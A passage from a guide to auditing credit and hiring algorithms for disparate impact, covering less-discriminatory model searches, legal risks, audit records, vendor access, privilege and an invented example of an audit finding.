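| Impact ratio (95% range) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.81) | 0.83 (0.77 to 0.90) | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.97) |
| Estimated default rate on approved loans | 3.00% | 3.05% | 3.40% |
| Expected profit | $474,000 | $471,000 | $392,000 |

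Before training the alternatives, the lender decided to accept a loss of up to 0.010 in AUC, because that is the decline at which it normally rebuilds a model. It resampled the 10,000 borrowers many times and compared the models on every resample to find the range for each difference. The whole range for alternative 1 is within the tolerance and the whole range for alternative 2 is outside it, so the lender provisionally chooses alternative 1. If the lender had set the tolerance after seeing the table, a manager could have picked a number to justify any of the three models.

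The current model and alternative 1 scored the same people, so the lender can compare their decisions directly to test whether the improvement is due to chance, even though the ranges for the first two impact ratios overlap. Suppose alternative 1 approves 70 Black applicants whom the current model refuses, and refuses 25 whom it approves. McNemar's statistic is then (70 − 25)² / 95, or about 21, so chance is a very poor explanation for the improvement.

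The lender still can't be confident that the new ratio is above 0.8, because the range extends down to 0.77 and the measured 0.83 is probably too high. If the lender trained 200 candidates and picked this one for its results, some of its advantage is likely to be luck. The lender should test it again on later applicants and loans not used in the search. If the new ratios are 0.81 for the alternative and 0.75 for the current model, with AUCs of 0.736 and 0.739, the improvement is smaller but still worthwhile. If both ratios are 0.75, the search has found no improvement. Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example of why this test matters. A rule that memorises individual applicants can be perfectly accurate on one dataset and have no disparity on another, yet be useless for the next applicant.

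Before switching to an alternative model, the lender should check how it affects other groups. Relman Colfax would not recommend an alternative that created a large new disparity by sex or age, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk much less accurately for another group. The lender should also repeat the tests of proxy use on the alternative, because opposing effects can cancel out in the overall ratio.

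### How much accuracy a firm must give up

Some lenders accept no loss at all. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies were "0 change" firms and justified this by their interest in profit. A lawyer at one bank did not think the law required unprofitable decisions. Upstart argued that it had less room for such a loss than an ordinary bank, because the lenders and investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy.

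Developers have usually tuned the current model to do well on the chosen measure, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse, and a firm that accepts no loss of performance will rarely adopt one. Refusing any loss may also be inconsistent. One interviewee asked why a firm that lets its model deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

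Upstart and its monitors never agreed on how to compare models. The monitors accepted an alternative if its estimated performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the current model's performance. Upstart directly estimated the difference in performance between the two models and the uncertainty in that difference. In the invented example, the uncertainty range for the current model's AUC is about 0.722 to 0.758, so the monitors' method would accept alternative 1 and narrowly reject alternative 2.

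Upstart's method would find no clear difference between the current model and alternative 1 in a sample of 10,000 borrowers. With 200,000 borrowers, it probably would find one, although the loss would still be only 0.002. The monitors' range would also narrow if it reflected only sampling error. Neither method shows whether the loss matters to the business, so the lender also needs a tolerance based on money or its normal practice.

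US law sets no exact figure. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative and others a "viable" one. HUD declined to adopt the stricter wording for housing in 2013, according to Relman Colfax, but the Office of Legal Counsel now takes a strict view for hiring. The legal paper by Black and colleagues, however, cites an early appeals court ruling that avoiding administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice. It also notes that the CFPB, in cases against Honda's and Toyota's finance companies, proposed alternatives that would have cost the companies interest income.

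On this evidence, the lender would struggle to defend rejecting alternative 1, which costs it less than 1 per cent of its expected profit. It has a much better argument for rejecting alternative 2, which costs it 17 per cent of that profit.

### Is choosing a model by its disparity disparate treatment?

To compare disparities, someone has to use data on race or sex. Many lenders fear that using such data anywhere in development counts as disparate treatment. Some therefore withhold the data, and sometimes the test results, from developers. One engineer told Black and colleagues that developers would hear only that they had to change a model, not what was wrong with it. The Office of Legal Counsel's objection to changes meant to alter the racial balance supports this caution.

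Black and colleagues argue in a legal paper that choosing between models is different from favouring an individual, because the lender applies the chosen model to everyone and no applicant's race affects their own score. They also argue that the Supreme Court's decision against affirmative action in college admissions does not prevent such a choice, because it concerned a constitutional rule that does not apply directly to private companies and rejected the use of race in decisions about individual applicants. But they accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. They were writing in 2024, before the recent federal changes.

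Some lenders' legal departments have accepted a compromise in which developers train models without protected data and use that data only to measure disparities in the finished candidates. This is easier to defend than a fairness penalty, but the distinction weakens as the search grows. A program that tests thousands of models and keeps adjusting the design in response to their disparities is using protected data to shape the model, even if race is never an input. One bank limits how often developers can run its bias estimator because repeated runs could indirectly reveal demographic information.

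No court decision settles the question for every method. The safest form of search seems to be choosing once, before deployment, from a small set of models that all meet a documented business need. A lender that wants to use a penalty or adversarial training should get legal advice first. Sharma also acknowledges that the law has not settled whether developers may use protected data to train an adjuster.

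### When a search is adequate

In court, the plaintiff usually has to identify an alternative. In a legal paper, Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to show that they made a reasonable search, because they hold the data and already compare many models for accuracy. Even with Upstart's cooperation, outside monitors needed most of two years to find viable alternatives, and by then the company had changed its model. Regulators have sometimes required companies to search. In 2020, for example, the CFPB required Upstart to research less discriminatory models that met its legitimate business needs.

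Under this proposal, a company would need a way to obtain group data, measure disparities, search for alternatives and decide whether to adopt them, and it would have to record why it stopped searching. The larger the disparity, the more it should spend on the search, and it could not use the money already spent on the current model as an excuse. A company that already tunes its model's settings automatically can add a disparity measure at little cost. Testing new data sources costs more, but may pay for itself if accuracy improves.

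A written procedure is weak evidence of a serious search. One engineer interviewed by Black and colleagues said that many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search to satisfy regulators. The auditor can check how many candidate models the developers trained, what they varied, and whether the company has ever adopted an alternative. If developers tried 3,000 versions to improve accuracy but dropped only five inputs to reduce disparity, the search was probably inadequate.

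Rejected models can create a legal problem because, as Black and colleagues suggest in their legal paper, they could be evidence that a company knew of a less discriminatory option. But in the experiment by Laufer and colleagues, even careful selection often passed over the model that later had the smallest disparity. The company should therefore keep every candidate's results on the data available at the time, so that it can show whether it could have identified the better model then. If later data show that a rejected model is better, the company should consider switching to it, even if the original decision was reasonable.

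### When to withdraw the system

Replacing a model with a less discriminatory one cannot fix every system. In their legal paper, Black and colleagues warn that the possibility of finding such a model should not excuse the use of fundamentally flawed algorithms, and that the best remedy may not be an algorithm at all.

An organisation should withdraw a system if its target does not measure the intended outcome and no available target would. It should also withdraw the system if the model is useful only because of inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic, or if a simple rule works as well with less disparity. Suppose 62 per cent of the people an employer hires through its model perform well, compared with 61 per cent of those it hires by checking for a required licence and two years' experience. If the model's impact ratio is 0.70 and the simple rule's is 0.90, the employer has little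 reason to keep the model.

When nobody can explain or reduce a serious disparity, deciding whether to withdraw the system is harder, because its replacement may be worse. Earnest's underwriters, for example, had few written rules and recorded few of their reasons. Before withdrawing the system, the organisation should test the replacement on a sample of recent cases, using the same measures of accuracy and disparity. If the current harm is too serious to wait for the test, the organisation can suspend automatic refusals and send those cases to trained staff with written criteria.

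Withdrawing a system does not help the people it has already refused. A lender can rescore recently refused applications under the new model or rule and invite everyone who would now qualify to reapply, whatever their group.

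## Organising the audit and its records

In a large organisation, the model owner, a risk function and internal auditors share the work of an audit. The model owner is the manager whose business uses the system, such as the head of mortgage lending, and answers for its results. The risk function, which does not report to the owner, runs most of the tests. Internal auditors then check the work of both, rerun a sample of the tests and report to the board of directors.

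### Independence and authority

US bank regulators issued new guidance on this division of work in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. Internal auditors would generally judge whether the testing is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, rather than repeat the testing themselves.

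The guidance is not enforceable and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes simple fixed rules from its definition of a model and does not cover generative AI. The audit should also cover these, including rules like Earnest's automatic refusal of non-citizens without green cards and language models that read loan files.

According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the previous guidance was more specific about testers' separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. These safeguards are still worth having, because testers whose bonuses depend on launching models have a reason to approve them. An internal auditor can check the testers' authority by asking when they last delayed or stopped a model. Testers who have never done so may not have the power to.

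*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares in-house teams, outside firms and a mixture of the two. Outside firms raise fewer doubts about independence, but the company has to show them sensitive information. Most lenders and employers are probably best served by the mixture, in which an internal head of audit brings in specialists, since few need a full-time expert on proxies. A small company with no risk function can ask a developer from another team to run the tests and a director who doesn't manage the system to receive the results.

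Auditors can also lose independence through the tools they use. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that language models prefer their own outputs, and that several AI judges with correlated errors provide fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. So an employer that screens CVs with a language model should not rely on the same model to evaluate the screening. The paper proposes grading independence instead of just declaring it. An audit report can help readers do this by stating who employs the testers, who sets their pay, whether they helped to build the system and which tools they share with its developers.

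### The five stages

The framework that Raji and colleagues published in 2020 divides an internal audit into five stages, each of which produces documents.

| Stage | Work | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | The product team's requirements and principles; the auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built the system and how, and start listing possible failures | A map of the people involved; interview notes; a review of past design records |
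| Artifact collection | Check that the necessary documentation exists | The auditors' checklist; the developers' model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Test results; a risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the aims and decide what to change | A repair plan by auditors and developers; a design history file; the auditors' summary report |

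Raji and colleagues apply the framework to two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that detects smiles, where a failure mostly means a disappointed customer. The other screens reports of child abuse, where a missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family. The second product might be cancelled as a result of its audit.

Raji and colleagues' framework tested systems before launch, against the organisation's own principles. It left open how similar the results for different groups must be. Later auditors have made the tests more concrete. *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias* (Hall, 2022) describes a law firm's practice of auditing against outside standards such as employment law. Hall advises starting with simple measures that have known thresholds, such as the impact ratio, because people outside the technical team can understand them.

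Hall also warns that a system can exclude people before it scores them. A blind applicant who cannot use an online test never enters the data, so the selection rates may look balanced. During mapping, the auditors should try to complete the application themselves with a screen reader and without a mouse.

A deployed system also needs repeated testing. Gomez and colleagues, who write about developers of the most advanced AI, judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. A lender could therefore test its model after every update and review its committees once a year.

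### What Earnest promised

Earnest's settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office is a useful benchmark because it publicly states what the regulator required of a lender. It binds only Earnest, but any organisation can compare its own arrangements with Earnest's commitments.

| Subject | Earnest's undertaking |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | An oversight team whose appointed chair answers for its work, the testing and the records; a steward for the fixed rules |
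| Employees' concerns | A way for anyone at the company to report possible bias to the team without repercussions |
| Model inventory, at least yearly | Each model's training algorithm, training and test data, live parameters, dates in use and fair-lending test results |
| Rule inventory | The features each fixed rule considers, its thresholds, its dates in use and its test results |
| Yearly tests | All underwriting models and fixed rules, with a separate yearly review of manual decisions |
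| Events that trigger extra tests | For example, a new or updated model, a credible complaint from an employee, new regulatory guidance or a change in industry practice |
| Retention | Records of automated and manual decisions for four years from the date of each decision |
| Account-level data | The inputs, the model's prediction, how the lender used it, the approval or refusal, any price offered and any later missed payments or default |
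| Refusal notices | Interpretable models, and a method of checking every reason on every notice |

Earnest also had 180 days to review its compliance, another 90 to correct any faults and another 60 to report to the office. Annual reports follow for three years.

The account-level data are the most useful to an auditor because they link each decision to its result. The lender can use them to calculate selection rates, run the equal-score test on approved loans and see how often staff overrode the model. The settlement does not mention data on race or sex, so the lender would still have to obtain or estimate these.

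Keeping records for four years is not enough for some purposes, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows private lawsuits for up to five years. A borrower may also default in the sixth year of a loan, when the lender may no longer have the inputs that led to the approval. Where privacy law allows, it is safer to keep decision records until the loan has ended and the time limit for claims has passed, with names stored separately.

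The list of trigger events should also include any other change to the objective record, such as a lower cut-off or an edited prompt, and any marked change in who applies.

### Files for reproducing one decision

Suppose an outside investigator asks why a lender refused a particular application two years ago. To reproduce the refusal, the investigator would need:

1. The application as the customer submitted it, and any credit report as it stood that day
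2. The code that turned this information into the model's inputs, and the resulting values
3. The exact model file, its version number and the software needed to run it
4. The fixed rules, cut-off and price table in force at the time
5. The log of the score, the result of each rule and the system's recommendation
6. Any override, with the name of the employee, the time and the reason
7. The notice sent to the customer, and the method that selected its reasons
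8. The objective record and the latest test results on that date
9. For an approved loan, the repayment history

The version number matters because if the lender was trying out two models on the same day, the inventory's dates would not show which one scored the customer. With a hosted language model, the vendor may have withdrawn the old version, so the lender should keep the full prompt and reply. An investigator can then at least reproduce every step after the reply.

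The internal auditors can test the files by picking 20 old decisions at random, including refusals and overrides, and giving the files to someone outside the lending team, who should be able to reproduce each score and outcome. If the log shows a score of 612 and the rerun gives 618, the lender may have overwritten the old credit report with a newer one. The test lets the lender find such problems before a regulator does. The auditors should also keep their own copy of the logs, because logs that the lending team can edit are weak evidence of what the team did.

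### Auditing a vendor's model

A buyer may never see a vendor's code or training data. The Federal Reserve accepts this but still expects banks to understand how a purchased model works, monitor it and compare its predictions with real outcomes. These checks depend mostly on records of the buyer's own cases, so the contract has to guarantee the buyer access to those records.

An employer should assume that a court will expect it to have its own records. In the lawsuit against Workday, the hiring-software company, the plaintiffs asked the court to make Workday hand over data on its customers' applicants. The judge refused in May 2026, finding that Workday did not control the data because its contract says the customer owns it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Yet Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the organisations that received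 demands for data had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

Before signing, a buyer should ask for:

- A downloadable record of every case, with the model version, the features in use, their settings and the score
- Permission to submit test cases to the live version, including pairs that differ only in a sign of group membership
- Notice of each update, and enough time with both versions to run them on the same cases
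- Written answers about the target variable, the training population and any fairness constraints
- Permission to show all of this to regulators, courts and outside auditors
- A complete copy of the records when the contract ends

Vendors have good reasons to protect their code, and a small employer may have little bargaining power. One compromise is a clean room, where an auditor could inspect the code without taking a copy. Gomez and colleagues list clean rooms among the ways to manage auditors' access to sensitive information. A buyer can also do without the code if it has the case records and can run its own tests. If the vendor refuses both, the buyer cannot find out how the system treats people and should not let it reject anyone.

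### Whether lawyers should direct the work

In the US, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Workday used it to withhold its bias tests, including the data, code and results. Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. Only people needed for that advice had access, and Workday had not submitted the tests to a regulator. A magistrate judge ruled that the tests were privileged, and the district judge upheld the ruling in June 2026.

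Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by lawyers who defend employers, treats the ruling as a model but notes its limits. The privilege covers the lawyers' choices about what to analyse, but not the raw data. It probably would not cover routine compliance tests, and a company that cites its good results in its defence may have to disclose the rest. The ruling does not bind other courts. Workday also had to hand over its official filings on its workforce, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

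US lenders have a separate protection under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*. Government agencies and applicants cannot obtain the results of a voluntary "self-test" for use in a case under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the bureau's 2026 rule deleted only a small part of this section.

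The protection covers only self-tests that create information the lender could not get from its existing files. Sending in fictitious applicants or surveying real ones qualifies, but a statistical analysis of past loans does not, so most of an audit, including the comparison of approval rates, is not protected. If the test shows a probable violation, the protection also requires the lender to correct the cause and compensate any applicant whom the test identifies as a victim. The protection does not apply to a lawsuit filed solely under a state's fair-lending law, and the lender loses it by publishing the results or using them as a defence.

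Lawyers' advice about research records can also be improper. In the D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a consumer-protection case, the judge read messages in which Meta's researchers relayed their lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. In October 2025 the judge ordered Meta to hand over the messages, under an exception to attorney-client privilege for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that the advice had done so, which is a lower standard than proof.

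Courts have since disagreed about Meta's privilege claims. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supported Meta's appeal, reports that the District's highest court declined to overturn the order in July. In June, a federal magistrate judge had rejected a challenge to Meta's privilege claims over messages in which in-house lawyers urged changes to a slide deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In August, another federal judge refused to let Meta broadly block a former researcher from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his work, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

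It makes sense for most organisations to run the regular audit as ordinary business and ask lawyers for separate advice about its findings. Tests protected by legal privilege have to be kept secret, even from the developers who would have to repair the model. Favro, in *AI Governance*, recommends restricting such data to lawyers and the technical experts who work under them. A company that hides its tests also cannot easily benefit from rules like California's, which treat bias testing as evidence. A company that expects a lawsuit has more reason to commission a privileged analysis, but its lawyers should never edit the regular audit's findings.

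### Faults that nobody repairs

A manager may reasonably worry that a written finding will become a plaintiff's best evidence. If a lender records in March that a rule excludes people unfairly and is still using the rule in December, it can hardly claim that it did not know about the problem.

Keeping no record is also risky. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office repeatedly alleged that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unlawful, and a company can't rebut "should have known" by showing that it didn't know. Staff will also discuss faults in chat messages, as Earnest's underwriters did, whether or not anyone writes a formal finding, so the company is better off if its records also show how it responded.

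An organisation with 30 findings and enough developers to fix five should begin with the faults that harm the most people most seriously. For each of the others, it can schedule a later repair and limit the harm in the meantime, for example by sending the affected refusals to trained staff for review. If managers accept a disparity because no workable alternative exists, a senior manager should sign the reasons and set a date to reconsider the decision.

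An auditor can usually support a factual finding such as "Women's selection rate was 0.74 of men's" but not a legal conclusion such as "the model illegally discriminates", so reports need careful wording. The organisation should also be careful about what its policies promise, as the allegation about Earnest's missing compliance certificates shows.

### Audit-washing

Critics argue that many audits mainly protect the organisation's reputation. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance about a harmful system. One example is a privacy assessment submitted by Google, which suggested perfect compliance even though courts ruled against some of the company's services during the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, which may be easy to meet.

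Independent auditors do not necessarily solve the problem. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union and a partner at Relman Colfax, the law firm that also monitored Upstart. Their final report called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Facebook was not obliged to adopt any of their proposals, and replied that it would adopt more of them, but not all.

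A weak standard can cause false assurance as well. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites New York City's hiring audits, which can satisfy the law without being a complete assessment of bias. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, more than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. (Two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals, so this says more about research than about companies' practice.)

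Defenders of internal audits reply that outsiders usually see only a system's outputs. Raji and colleagues point out that employees can examine the training data and earlier versions of a model, and that the records they keep can help outside auditors later. The researchers concede that internal auditors share the organisation's interests. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that outsiders distrust internal audits partly because companies rarely publish the results.

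Other proposals are meant to make outside auditors more trustworthy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI developers, recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

These measures would help but would not have made Facebook act on its report. The best evidence against audit-washing is what the organisation changed. The board should therefore see how many findings the auditors made, how many the owners fixed on time and how many fixes passed a re-test. If the company mentions the audit in public, it should name the product, the groups and the period tested, and say how much data was missing, because customers learn almost nothing from a phrase like "independently audited for bias".

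### An example of a finding

A good finding lets a reader who was not involved in the audit see what is wrong and check later whether someone fixed it. The invented example below concerns a US mortgage lender, which the law requires to record applicants' race.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Mortgage approval, model version 4.2, in use since 2 March 2026 |
| Fault | The model deducts points for living in district A and for applying at the district A branch. Nobody approved either input, and the objective record gives no reason for them. |
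| Evidence | The model's weights; the decision log from March to August; a rerun of every application without the two deductions. A second analyst reproduced the results. |
| Size | The lender approved 2,000 of 4,000 white applicants (50%) and 370 of 1,000 Black applicants (37%), an impact ratio of 0.74. Without the deductions it would have approved 2,040 and 425, a ratio of 0.83. |
| People affected | 104 applicants refused only because of the deductions: 55 Black, 40 white and 9 who did not state their race |
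| Missing data | 600 further applicants did not state their race; the lender approved 276 of them (46%) |
| Cause | A developer added the inputs in February, and the release process did not compare the model with the list of approved inputs |
| Owner | The head of mortgage lending, by name |
| Immediate step | From 21 September, underwriters with written criteria review every refusal that depends on the deductions |
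| Deadline | A retrained model without the two inputs by 11 December; by 31 December, an invitation to reapply for all 104 people |
| Re-test | On release, by a tester who did not work on the repair; again on 11 June 2027, using six months of real decisions |

The lender should decide what counts as passing before it begins the repair. On the release date, changing an applicant's district or branch should not change any decision, and the new model's accuracy should be within the lender's usual tolerance. The tester should also check that no other input has become a proxy in place of district or branch. In June, the tester recalculates the impact ratio and its range of uncertainty, and checks that no other group has become worse off.

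The repair would still leave a ratio of about 0.83, so the search for a less discriminatory alternative continues under a separate finding. Only the internal auditors, not the head of mortgage lending, can close either finding, and they do so after seeing the re-test. If the repair is late or fails, the auditors tell the board.
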